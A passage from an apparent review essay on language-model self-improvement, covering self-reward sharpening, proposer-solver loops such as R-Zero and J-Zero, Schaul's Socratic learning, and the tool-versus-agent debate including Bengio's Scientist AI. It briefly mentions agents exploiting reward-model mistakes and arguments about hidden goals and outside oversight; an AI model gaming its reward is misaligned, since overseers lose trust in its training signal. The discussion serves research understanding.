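where ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. A smaller β, which means a weaker penalty, gives a sharper model. With β = 1, training squares every probability before rescaling. In the example above, the best response rises from 0.36 to about 0.52, and with β = 0.25 it rises to about 0.86. Once a response has more than half the probability, greedy decoding is certain to find it, so sharpening doesn't need to go all the way. The formula resembles lowering the temperature, except that it applies to whole responses and not to one token at a time.

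Both methods can strengthen only the responses they come across. The theory expresses this as a coverage coefficient:

C = E[1/π(y\*(x) | x)]

Here y\*(x) is the model's most probable response to x, and E is the average over prompts. The fraction is the average number of attempts the model needs to produce that response. If the response has a probability of 0.2, this takes 5 attempts, and if it has a probability of 0.001, it takes 1,000. When half the prompts are of each kind, C is about 500, and nearly all of that comes from the prompts that need 1,000 attempts.

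The main theorem for best-of-N fine-tuning says how many sampled responses are enough. Suppose the goal is a model that gives the best response with probability at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts. Up to a constant, and leaving out a term for the chance that training fails, the number needed is

m ≈ C · log|Π| · log(1/δ) / (δ · ε²)

where |Π| is the number of different models that training could produce. The theorem also assumes that one of these can reproduce the best-of-N responses. For a fixed δ, a second theorem shows that this is close to the best possible in the worst case for any method that draws a set number of responses per prompt and reads their probabilities. Poor coverage therefore makes sharpening expensive, and for long responses C can be astronomically large.

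Reinforcement learning can sometimes escape this limit if it deliberately explores responses unlike those it has tried. For one simple class of models, Audrey Huang and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed depends on the number of features the model uses and not on coverage. Their proof also assumes that the best response beats the runner-up by a clear margin. These are strong assumptions, and the result does not show that exploration would need as few samples in a large language model.

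The theorems do not guarantee that the response with the highest self-reward is correct, but the experiments are fairly encouraging. When the researchers drew 50 responses and kept the most probable, the result beat a single random draw for every pairing of model and task, though it did not always beat greedy decoding. Every extra token lowers a response's probability, so choosing the most probable response favours short answers, which can leave out necessary reasoning. This is why GPT-3.5 got worse on GSM8K as the number of draws increased.

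They also fine-tuned two small models on responses selected this way. Phi-3.5-Mini, a Microsoft model, improved on its original greedy accuracy by about 19% on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, but by only about 2% on GSM8K. These figures probably overstate the method's benefit, because they are for the best version saved during each run, and picking that version requires an answer key.

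### The gap between judging and producing

Whether a model's self-reward is any good can be measured directly. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as the improvement a model would get from filtering or reweighting its answers by its own judgement:

gap = J(answers weighted by the model's judgement) − J(all answers)

J is the average score against the true answers. Suppose a model writes 100 answers, 50 of them right. If it accepts 40 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, 40 of the 60 accepted answers are right, so accuracy rises from 50% to about 67%, a gap of 17 percentage points. If it accepts 40 right answers and 40 wrong ones, the gap is zero, and training on the accepted answers would not improve the model. The gap depends on how the model judges its answers, so Song and colleagues can measure it before any training.

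A strong model has fewer mistakes left to catch, and they tend to be subtler. Song and colleagues therefore also calculate a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the distance to a perfect score. In the example it is 17 out of a possible 50 points, or about a third. The relative gap on mathematics problems grew steadily with pretraining computation under some judging methods, such as having the model reason before giving a mark. The absolute gap showed no such trend. The smallest models had little or no gap under most methods, although they got some answers right. When the researchers repeatedly trained models on their own selected answers, the gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds in both large and small models.

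On some tasks, checking an answer should be easier than producing one. A small sudoku has four rows, four columns and four blocks, each of which must contain the numbers 1 to 4. Checking a completed grid takes 12 simple comparisons, whereas filling one in may require trying a number and taking it back. But a model has to be able to check the grid to use this advantage, and only the largest models that Song and colleagues tested could use it. Qwen-2 with 72 billion weights solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering its answers by its own judgement added 17 points. The version with 7 billion weights solved 2.1% and gained nothing from filtering.

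Trivia questions don't seem to offer this advantage. If a model has never learned who won an election, it has nothing to check a proposed name against. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the Qwen-2 models had gaps below one percentage point at every size, although the largest got 41% right.

Later work by Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) complicates this. In *The Future of Facts*, they trained models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. When training moved on to other material, they lost the ability to produce the answer sooner than the ability to recognise it.

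Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT 5.4. The model was correct about half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When shown scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones.

These results conflict with the earlier finding less than they seem to, because Davidson and colleagues mostly showed models candidate answers from outside, while Song and colleagues had models judge their own. A model may easily reject a random wrong score but still accept a wrong score it produced itself. A gap on facts also depends on some earlier exposure to those facts. For lottery numbers, which few texts repeat, neither ability became reliable.

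*The Future of Facts* also reports what happened when researchers replaced an invented fact with a newer version and continued training. The models produced the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. This is a problem for closed loops, because a model in this state can't use its own judgement to remove outdated answers.

Some evidence also suggests that self-improvement has no strict minimum model size. *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision* reports that even models with fewer than a billion weights were better at evaluating text than at generating it. Training on their own evaluations raised accuracy on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 31.2% to 37.1%. The minimum size therefore seems to depend on the task and on how researchers ask the model for its judgement.

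### Confidence, agreement and raw samples

Recent methods differ mainly in what they use as the self-reward. *TTRL* (2025) uses a majority vote as the reward for reinforcement learning, so a response earns a point if it reaches the most common answer. The model trains on the test questions themselves, without seeing the answers. Wilson and colleagues report that training one Qwen model this way on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, raised the accuracy of a vote among 64 of its answers to the same problems from 66.4% to 85.2%.

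Other methods reward certainty and need no vote. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) gives a common measure of how certain a model is about its next token:

confidence = −(1/k) · Σⱼ log P(j)

The sum covers the k most probable tokens. For k = 2, the confidence is about 2.0 if those tokens have probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, and about 0.7 if they have probabilities of 0.5 each. Intuitor, a method from *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), uses a similar measure as its only reward. In mathematics, it matched training on true answers.

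A model that learns from its own feedback can become more certain without becoming more accurate. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) questions whether rewarding average certainty produces sustained gains. It proposes comparing the certainty of several responses to the same question and using only some of the resulting feedback. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) finds that rewards from inside the model sharpen its initial distribution, and that training often succeeds at first and then collapses.

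In self-distillation, a model learns from its own outputs as if they came from a teacher. The simplest version does not select them. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, had models from several companies write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems. They removed only empty or one-line answers, without testing whether the rest were correct, and fine-tuned each model on its own solutions. All six models improved. On the LiveCodeBench benchmark, the share of problems that a 30-billion-weight Qwen model solved at the first attempt rose from 42.4% to 55.3%.

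They explain this by distinguishing two kinds of position in code. At a "lock", such as the name of an already defined variable, only one token is correct. At a "fork", such as the start of a function, several approaches could work. A low temperature reduces errors at locks but makes the model take the same approach every time, while a high temperature gives variety at forks but causes more errors at locks. Even a 0.1% chance of a fatal error at each token would make 39% of 500-token programs fail.

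When Zhang and colleagues sampled the training solutions, they blocked the least probable tokens. Training on the results made those tokens permanently rarer at the locks but kept several options open at the forks. Adjusting the original model's temperature could not do both, and never raised its score above 43.5%. The training used no information about which programs worked, though the researchers did compare temperature settings on the same benchmark.

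More elaborate versions also select among the model's answers. In CANON, a method from *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), a frozen copy of the model is given a solution that reached the majority answer. Training then moves the model's probabilities at every token towards the copy's, without giving the model that solution. This feedback is much more detailed than a single point for matching the majority answer. After training, the model solved problems that it had failed in all 32 earlier attempts. It may already have been able to solve them, since a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would fail 32 times in a row about 72% of the time.

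In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a model reviews its own solutions in several stages and trains on those that pass. This improved Qwen3 models in mathematics, science and coding without a teacher, tools or known correct answers. The paper warns that the model can accept flawed solutions, and that training on them can make it more confident in bad reasoning.

### Whether this only reshuffles probability

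All these methods shift probability from some answers to others, as does any training, including pretraining, because a model's probabilities always add up to 1. The test of self-improvement is whether the model does better on an independent measure, and in many of these experiments it does. Greater reliability is a substantial benefit because small gains at each step multiply. In the earlier example of a twenty-step proof, going from 95% to 99% per step raises the chance of finishing from 36% to 82%, even if the model could already do every step before.

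There is still a limit, which Audrey Huang and colleagues acknowledge. According to a theorem called the data-processing inequality, processing data cannot add information about whatever the data describe. If W stands for the facts about the world, then

I(W; model after training) ≤ I(W; model before training)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The inequality holds if everything else that enters the loop, such as the random numbers used for sampling, is unrelated to W. Real experiments don't quite meet this condition, because people usually choose the questions, and a question can itself carry information.

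Having information in this sense is different from being able to use it. The rules of sudoku and the numbers already in the grid fully determine the solution, yet most of the models Song and colleagues tested could seldom find it. Chaehee Song, Minseok Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models*, give another example. When a question arrives, their system has the model write five similar problems with solutions, trains it briefly on them, and only then asks for an answer. Average accuracy on seven mathematics tests rose by about six percentage points. The system adapts the model to a single question, so this is not a lasting gain, but it does show that a model can get more out of what it already has without anyone giving it a new fact. (How far such computation can go is a larger question.)

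A model cannot draw out facts that its training data neither state nor imply. It would never learn that one of the delivery company's depots records its times in hours, however many median programs it wrote, voted on and trained on.

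## The view that a closed system can keep improving by setting itself tasks

In most of the experiments described so far, a model trained on a fixed set of questions and had less to gain as it learned to answer them reliably. A more ambitious view is that a system can avoid this limit by writing its own questions and making them harder as it improves, so that it need never run out of useful practice. AlphaZero did something similar in Go and chess by playing against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did. But most uses of language have no equivalent of the rules that determine who won a board game.

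### A conversation with no outside observations

Tom Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes the fullest argument for this view in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024). He asks readers to imagine a circle of philosophers, starting with Socrates and his followers, who talk for thousands of years without ever going out to observe anything. He then asks how much knowledge and wisdom they would have produced by now. He calls this kind of improvement Socratic learning.

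In his formal version, a closed system contains an agent that changes over time. An observer outside the system measures how well the agent performs but cannot pass the results back in. The agent therefore has to learn from some internal substitute for the observer's judgement, such as a reward function. Schaul claims that it can master any ability the observer cares about if three conditions hold:

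- **Feedback.** The internal feedback carries enough information to learn from and stays in line with the observer's judgement.
- **Coverage.** The agent's data stay broad enough to include everything the observer cares about.
- **Scale.** The system has enough computation and memory.

Language suits such a system because an agent that reads and writes text can use its own outputs as inputs. A robot can't do this, since it puts out motor commands and takes in camera images, and it needs a world to turn one into the other. People also do much of their intellectual work in language, which can describe things at many levels of abstraction. It can even extend itself, as it did when people developed formal mathematics and programming languages from ordinary speech. (Schaul calls the process recursive self-improvement, but he requires only that outputs become inputs, not that the system gets better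 at improving itself.)

He considers scale a temporary problem, because computing power keeps growing. Coverage seems more manageable than it once did, since a model trained on much of the internet can produce endless varied text, though it may be hard to keep that text from narrowing. He does not rank the conditions, but he clearly finds feedback the hardest to meet. He says no current method of training language models provides feedback good enough for Socratic learning. The next-token loss rewards resemblance to existing text and gives no guidance beyond it. Human preferences are the right standard, but a system that needs people to express them isn't closed. A reward model, which learns to predict those preferences, can run without people, but the agent may learn to exploit its mistakes. Reinforcement learning can't fix this, because it uses feedback to correct behaviour and has no way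 to correct the feedback itself.

Schaul imagines an agent that writes mathematical proofs and earns a point whenever a proof checker accepts a new one. It also writes lemmas, smaller results that help with later proofs, and eventually has enough of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved when he wrote. He counts the proof checker as part of the closed system, though on the stricter definition of a closed loop it is an external check. He admits that the example avoids most of the feedback problem.

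The general claim is hard to dispute, since few people would doubt that the agent could improve if the feedback always pointed in the right direction and the data covered everything that mattered. The proposal for meeting these conditions is easier to dispute.

### Many narrow games

Schaul takes the term "language game" from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein and defines it as a set of rules, written as code, for one or more players who read and write text and each receive a numerical score at the end. Debates, negotiations and twenty questions can all take this form. In twenty questions, a short program can count the questions and compare the final guess with the secret word. Playing a game produces new data, and the score provides feedback on that data.

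A single game that taught everything would need a score for good thinking in general, and nobody knows how to write one. Schaul therefore proposes many narrow games. Each can have its own reliable score, and together they can cover a broad range of abilities. Because the games are code, an agent that writes code could also invent new ones.

Something still has to decide which games are worth playing, and Schaul calls this a meta-critic. It can wait until the agent has played a game for a while and then judge whether the game did more good than harm, which should be easier than judging every answer. The feedback problem remains because the meta-critic has to assess whether practice at twenty questions made the agent better at what the observer wants, and the observer is outside the system. A set of test tasks could stand in for the observer, but somebody would have to supply it in advance.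 Schaul leaves open whether an internal measure, such as how fast the agent is learning, would be good enough for agents that invent their own games. He also says that anyone who builds a superhuman system this way should keep checking it from outside and adjust it when necessary.

### One round of proposer-solver training

The experiments are much simpler than this proposal. In R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang, Wenhao Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, describe, two copies of one language model take different roles. The proposer writes mathematics problems and the solver attempts them. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), running code settles whether an answer is right, but R-Zero relies on the solver's own majority vote. One round goes like this:

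1. The proposer writes a problem.
2. The solver, whose weights are frozen for now, answers it ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label. Suppose six answers are 12, three are 14 and one is 9. The label is 12, and the agreement is 0.6.
3. The proposer earns a reward of 1 − 2 · |agreement − ½|, which is 0.8 here. It would earn 1 if five answers agreed and 0 if all ten did. A penalty discourages repetition: if a tenth of the batch were near-copies of this problem, the reward would fall to 0.7.
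4. Reinforcement learning updates the proposer so that it writes more problems of the kind that earned high rewards. Its weights are then frozen.
5. The updated proposer writes 8,000 problems, and the solver answers each of them ten times. A program keeps the problems on which between three and seven answers match the label.
6. The solver trains on these problems. Each new answer earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

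The training algorithm explains the preference for middling difficulty. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If six of ten answers match the label, the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each matching answer gets a weight of +0.82 and each of the others gets −1.22. If all ten match, every reward equals the average, so the solver learns nothing from the problem. The rewards vary most when half the answers match.

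But the majority answer is more likely to be wrong when the solver's answers are split. If the correct answer in the example above is 14, the solver trains towards 12. The proposer therefore earns its highest rewards for problems whose labels are fairly unreliable. Discarding problems with fewer than three matching answers removes some of the worst problems, including many that are ambiguous or make no sense.

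### Gains that peak and then fall

R-Zero improves models at first, but their scores fall with further rounds. With Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights, the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 48.1% after one round, then to 48.4% and 49.1%, before falling to 46.5% after the fourth. A model with 0.6 billion weights peaked after the first round and one with 1.7 billion after the second, so larger models improved for longer but still declined. Training the proposer helped, since problems from an untrained proposer raised the 4-billion-weight model's average only to about 45%. The closed loop also made later training on labelled problems more effective, by up to 2.35 points for the 4-billion-weight model.

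Chengsong Huang and colleagues then checked the labels on 200 problems from each of the first three rounds, treating the answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as correct. By that standard, 79% of the labels were right in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The problems had become harder, as intended. A solver saved after the first round got 59% of the first-round problems right but only 47% of the third-round ones. Huang acknowledged to VentureBeat that the falling label accuracy is a fundamental problem for this kind of training.

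Inaccurate labels may not be the only problem. After three rounds, the solver's ordinary answers to the third-round problems were right about half the time, so it should still have been able to learn from labels that were 63% accurate.

The problems were also becoming less varied. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang et al., 2025) reran R-Zero and measured how many different word pairs its problems contained. The score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It later recovered, but only because the problems had become extremely long, and longer texts contain more different pairs. Yu and colleagues think that length also accounts for much of the increase in difficulty. A proposer rewarded for making the solver's answers disagree can do so with long-winded problems that need no deeper reasoning.

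Their alternative, R-Few, adds a small amount of human guidance. The proposer sees up to five human examples each time it writes a problem, and the solver trains on a mixture of human and generated problems. The examples come from WebInstruct, a set of 232,000 questions and answers collected from the web. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 49.9% over nine tests before training and 53.7% after R-Zero. With R-Few, it reached 55.1% using 1% of WebInstruct and 56.7% using 5%, slightly above the 56.0% of a model trained on the whole set. Variety and length stayed stable. About 11,600 human examples were therefore enough to prevent much of the drift. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to train with little human data, but it doesn't support the claim that a system can keep improving without human examples.

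### Tasks without a right answer

Majority voting does not work for essays or advice, because no two answers are the same. Chengsong Huang, Haolin Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, replace the vote with hints. The proposer writes a request and a hint about how to answer it. The solver answers without the hint, and a program then calculates how much less probable that answer would have been if the solver had seen the hint:

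δ = (1/T) · Σₜ [log p(aₜ | request) − log p(aₜ | request, hint)]

Here aₜ is the answer's t-th token, T is the number of tokens in the answer, and each probability also depends on the tokens before it. If the hint halved the probability of every token, δ would be about 0.69. The proposer's reward is δ minus penalties for long hints and repeated requests. The solver also writes a second answer, this time given the hint, and is trained to prefer it to the original answer when given only the request.

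The weakness is that δ measures how much a hint changes an answer, not whether the hint improves it. A hint to write in rhyme would also make a plain answer much less probable. The researchers discard the half of pairs with the highest δ, partly because those hints may give the solution away, but nothing in the loop checks that the remaining hints help. They also prove that an idealised version of the method approaches the best possible solver, but the guarantee weakens as more pairs are in the wrong order.

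The reported gains are small. Over two rounds, the average of seven scores for chat, instruction following and mathematics rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B-Base, and from 42.77 to 43.90 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Chengsong Huang and colleagues give no results for a third round.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) adds a judge, a separate model that scores the solver's answers and trains alongside the proposer and the solver. The solver's reward is its score, and the proposer gets a higher reward when the solver scores badly. Training the judge on its own scores would only reinforce its mistakes, so it learns from pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how it was produced. In some pairs, the solver's answer should beat the proposer's, because only the solver trains to answer. In others, an answer assembled from the solutions to several smaller tasks should beat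 the solver's single attempt at the whole task.

To test these assumptions, Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, compare the answers. The solver's answers beat the proposer's in 88% of comparisons in the first round and in about 66% later, as the tasks became hard for both. The assembled answers won 21% of comparisons at first, reached a majority in the fourth round, and later won 70% to 80%. So for the first three rounds, most pairs of this second kind trained the judge to prefer the worse answer.

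J-Zero is still the best evidence of sustained improvement. Qwen3-4B-Base improved through all ten rounds, from 44.9 to 54.4 on tests with definite answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones. In the same experiments, R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two rounds. However, J-Zero's judge began as a reward model already trained on preferences curated by people and AI systems. When the researchers kept this judge frozen, the solver still gained 7.8 of the 9.5 points on the tests with definite answers and 6.8 of the 11.2 points on the open-ended ones. The outside judge was therefore enough for most of the gain, although training it helped the solver keep improving after the third round.

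### What people and other models supplied

The "zero" in these names means that people supplied no training tasks or answers. They supplied a good deal else:

| System | Starting models | Guidance for writing tasks | Source of judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | Pretrained Qwen and Llama-based models | Researchers restricted the tasks to mathematics, where a program can compare answers | The solver's majority vote |
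| G-Zero | A pretrained Qwen model and a Llama model already trained to follow instructions | A prompt written by people lists types of task and limits mathematics and logic to about one in six | Changes in the solver's own probabilities, with hand-written filters for length and repetition |
| J-Zero | Pretrained Qwen models, with a Llama model in a further test | A fixed instruction and a required format | A reward model trained elsewhere, then updated in the loop |
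| R-Few | Pretrained Qwen models | Up to five human examples per prompt | The solver's vote, plus human answers |

R-Zero and G-Zero are closed loops in the strict sense. J-Zero is not, because its first judge came from outside, and neither is R-Few.

People also chose the benchmarks, which showed when each system was at its best. Chu and colleagues, for example, stopped each method when its average score on either group of tests began to drop, and kept the last version before the drop. Schaul's closed system could not do this, because it never receives the observer's measurements. Without those measurements, R-Zero would have kept training past its best round. A closed system therefore needs some internal sign that further training has stopped helping.

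### When a new round adds nothing new

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) raise the main objection from within this line of research in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*. They ran six self-training methods, including R-Zero, for 15 rounds each on Qwen3-4B-Base. Accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell in all six. They argue that this happens because the training text eventually contains almost nothing that was not in the previous round's text, so the model keeps practising what it already does.

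They call their measure learnable information gain. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's problems and answers, then compare how well it predicts the next round's text:

C = average loss on the new round − average loss on the previous round

If the small model's loss per token is 1.2 on the old text and 1.5 on the new, C is 0.3. If the losses are equal, C is zero and the new round looks much like the old one. For a small model that fits the old text perfectly, the loss on the new text equals that text's entropy (a measure of its variety, written H) plus the distance between the two distributions. This gives

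C = KL(new ‖ old) + H(new) − H(old)

so C is high when the text has moved into new territory or become more varied. In all six runs, it fell below a tenth of its first-round value between one and four rounds before accuracy peaked.

Wang and colleagues looked most closely at a loop that checked answers against known correct ones. The loop was not closed, because it had this external check, but accuracy on 500 held-out problems still fell from 43.0% in the fourth round to 28.9% in the fifteenth. The share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the average number of different correct solutions per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4. Wrong labels can't explain these declines, because the labels were right. The loss of variety is therefore separate from R-Zero's falling label accuracy, and a better judge might not fix it.

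The paper also applies the data-processing inequality to each round, but a limit on information does not explain why accuracy should fall. C measures how unfamiliar the text is, not the kind of information that the inequality limits. Because a proposer that began to write nonsense would raise C, a high value does not show that the model is learning anything true, though a low value is a useful warning that further rounds will not help.

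Wang and colleagues based two fixes on the measure. One gives more weight to problems and answers that the small model finds hard to predict, and the other stops training when C stays low for two rounds. With neither fix, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 50.2% on the mathematics benchmarks. Reweighting alone raised this to 51.3%, stopping alone to 52.5%, and the two together to 53.6%. Adding problems from public collections, chosen because they resembled the ones the model got wrong, then raised the average to 55.7%, although the model still had to write the solutions itself. The two largest gains therefore came from stopping the closed loop and from adding outside problems.

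Schaul could reply that he would expect this from a system that plays only one game. He doubted that his philosophers could play any single game for thousands of years. R-Zero scores every problem in every round by the same rule, and G-Zero varies the topics but not the scoring. A system with hundreds of separately scored games might not narrow in the same way if it could reliably choose among them, but none of these experiments tests such a system.

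## The view that any generator can become an agent

R-Zero's models only write problems and solutions, but a programmer could connect them to a web browser or a laboratory oven without changing their weights. Some researchers conclude that "generative" and "agentic" describe ways of using a model. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether generative models can improve without acting, because any of them will act once someone connects it to such tools.

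### How a short program makes an agent

Suppose a laboratory wants to know the temperature at which a glue fails. A language model can run the search with the help of a short program:

1. The program writes a text that states the goal and explains that the line "TEST 50" will heat a sample to 50 °C.
2. The model continues the text. People who have a goal and a way to pursue it usually do so, so a likely continuation is "TEST 50".
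3. The program recognises the command, switches on the oven, and adds "held" or "failed" to the text.
4. The model continues the longer text, and the program carries out the next command. This goes on until the model writes an answer.

In symbols, one round is

aₜ ∼ p(· | hₜ)

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + aₜ + oₜ

Here hₜ is the text so far, aₜ is what the model writes, oₜ is the result that comes back, and + joins texts. The weights determine p, which is the same in every round. If oₜ is always empty, this is ordinary text generation.

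*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls such a program a scaffold, another word for a harness. Developers often train models further to use tools more reliably, but the loop can work without this. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should build something other than agents, yet it accepts that a scaffold can direct a model trained only on human text towards a goal. The model writes what a person with that goal would presumably write, and the scaffold carries it out.

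### Showing a plan or carrying it out

The argument was originally about safety. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised a charity that feared superhuman AI would pursue badly chosen goals. He thought the institute had neglected a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the data they have. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool only displays it. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and shows the best one, which the driver is free to ignore.

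Karnofsky found this reassuring, because programmers can leave out the instruction to act. But somebody else can add it just as easily.

He also considered the objection that a tool might need to collect data, and therefore to act. He answered that a tool treats its data as fixed. If more data would help, it displays what to collect and why, and people decide whether to collect it. He allowed that people could gradually stop reviewing these proposals as the process proved reliable. But by then the system would be carrying out its own plans for collecting data, which makes it an agent on his definition, even if there was no clear point at which it became one.

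Karnofsky did not think self-improvement required an agent. He suggested a process that would run for a set number of rounds and then produce a better tool, which is roughly how R-Zero works.

### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would be better than tools at learning as well as acting, because they can choose what to learn from. For example, suppose the glue fails somewhere between 0 and 100 °C, and the laboratory wants to narrow the range to 0.1 °C. Testing at random temperatures takes about 2,000 tests on average. If each test splits the remaining range in half, ten are enough, because 100/2¹⁰ is just under 0.1. In general, the number of tests needed to reach an error of ε is proportional to 1/ε when they are chosen at random, and to log(1/ε) when the learner chooses them.

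Branwen cites these rates for a toy problem, and most real problems are less tidy, but the same idea applies in many places. A system can choose which parts of an input to examine, how long to compute, which examples to train on, and how to design a new network. R-Zero's proposer already makes one of these choices by favouring problems of medium difficulty.

The ten tests are enough only because the oven always gives the correct result. Suppose the glue fails at 62 °C, but the model guesses the results instead of running the tests, and it starts by wrongly guessing that the glue fails at 50 °C. It will then spend its other nine guesses on temperatures below 50 °C and never reach 62 °C. Choosing tests well makes feedback more valuable but cannot replace it. This is a problem for R-Zero, which takes its labels from the solver's own vote.

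Branwen also offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always decline to act, in which case it is a tool, so the best agent cannot do worse than the best tool. Branwen adds two big conditions, that the agent has enough data to learn when acting helps and enough time to make up for what it loses by exploring. The proof compares the best possible systems, so it is weak evidence about the ones that training produces. Language models got most of their broad knowledge by predicting text they had no part in choosing, which the essay would not lead one to expect.

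The essay's boldest claim is that "a tool AI cannot lift itself up by its bootstraps", because it can only make its best guess from a fixed set of data. Taken literally, this is wrong, since models have improved by training on the answers they gave most often. Branwen could reply that selecting answers to train on is an action, but then almost every training method would count as agentic, and the claim would be true by definition.

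A better argument is that fixed data can leave out useful examples. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so records of their work rarely show what happens after one. A set of random robot-arm movements may not contain a single successful grip. A robot can collect the examples it lacks by trying its best movement so far, observing the result and trying a better one.

### Agents inside a predictor

Branwen had thought the worry that a tool might contain its own planners was mostly theoretical. That view changed with GPT-3, which imitated agents well even though OpenAI had trained it only to predict text.

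*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) explains how prediction can have this effect. What people write depends on their beliefs and aims, so a model that infers these can better predict what comes next. To demonstrate this, Andreas invented an encyclopaedia with three types of author. Type A believed one set of statements, type B believed another, and type O believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Each article had a single author but no byline.

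Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles. A linear formula could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas set the internal state to its average for type A, the network generated type A's statements 89% of the time. The network could imitate an author with consistent beliefs even though the network as a whole had no consistent beliefs.

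Larger models show something similar. Andreas describes a test of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of the model's answers were true. The share rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts gave any information about the questions. A developer could make the gain last by training the model on the answers it gave under the Professor Smith prompt, much as other methods train a model on its majority answers.

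Some alignment researchers call such a model a simulator and compare it to the laws of physics. Those laws govern everything a chess player does, but only the player has the goal of winning. Similarly, a network can produce a character who pursues a goal and, in the next paragraph, another who thwarts it. On this view, the network is not an agent, but a character it produces may be.

The idea that a character, rather than the network, "wants" the answer fits pretraining well, because the network generates nothing during pretraining and isn't rewarded for influencing what happens next. It fits less well after reinforcement learning, which can reward outputs for their results. The distinction hardly matters for the laboratory, since the oven heats up either way.

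### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the distinction is worth building into the design of AI systems. He founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop what he calls Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the means to affect the world, and a preference for some outcomes over others. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would have restricted means to affect the world and no preferences about outcomes. One part would propose theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to estimate how probable an answer is.

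Scientist AI would also be trained differently from a language model. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, its training data would record contested claims only as statements somebody made. "The Earth is flat" would become "somebody claimed that the Earth is flat", and the system would have to work out from other evidence whether the claim was true. This partly answers Silver, who thinks a language model released among people who believe in a flat Earth would keep agreeing with them.

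Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe what the central component, the Predictor, should learn:

Q(y | x) ≈ P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Q is the Predictor's estimate of the probability that y is true in context x, P₀ is a set of starting probabilities, and Dₙ is a dataset of n observations. More computation can bring Q closer to the right-hand side, but only new data can improve the right-hand side. So the Predictor could get better without acting, up to the limit of what its data support. Research on sharpening suggests something similar about language models.

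The 2026 paper proves that, under several assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor if the effects of the Predictor's answers are never used as a reward. The argument is that serious harm would require many wrong answers that fit together, that such combinations are rare, and that nothing in training favours them. The proof covers hidden goals but not honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. It also assumes a reliable way to separate claims from facts, for which the paper sets requirements but gives no finished algorithm.

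Such a system could still help choose experiments. Suppose two theories of the glue are equally probable. A test can't distinguish them if its predicted result is the same under both. If the glue has a 90% chance of holding under one theory and a 10% chance under the other, the result provides about 0.53 bits of information on average, and 1 bit would be enough to identify the correct theory. A program can calculate this for every possible test and list the best ones. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that science could therefore do without reinforcement learning agents.

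This partly answers Branwen, because it shows that a system can select informative data using only predictions. The program still needs a goal, since someone has to decide that it should look for the most informative test rather than, say, the cheapest. Bengio and colleagues would put any such goal in scaffolding code that people can inspect, and have the Predictor check proposed actions for harm.

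The 2025 paper warns that anyone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to achieve a goal and telling it what happened. Bengio told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he had talked too much about non-agentic predictors when the demand was for agents, and that his approach was more compatible with agency than people had realised. He and Branwen therefore agree that a predictor can become an agent. They disagree about whether a system can learn as well without ever being rewarded for results, and neither the essay nor the proof settles that.

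### When a person carries out the experiment

Suppose the laboratory replaces the program that controls the oven with a technician, who reads "TEST 50", heats a sample and types "failed". The model receives the same text, and the equations for the loop do not change. So if the model was choosing the actions when the program carried them out, it is still choosing them now.

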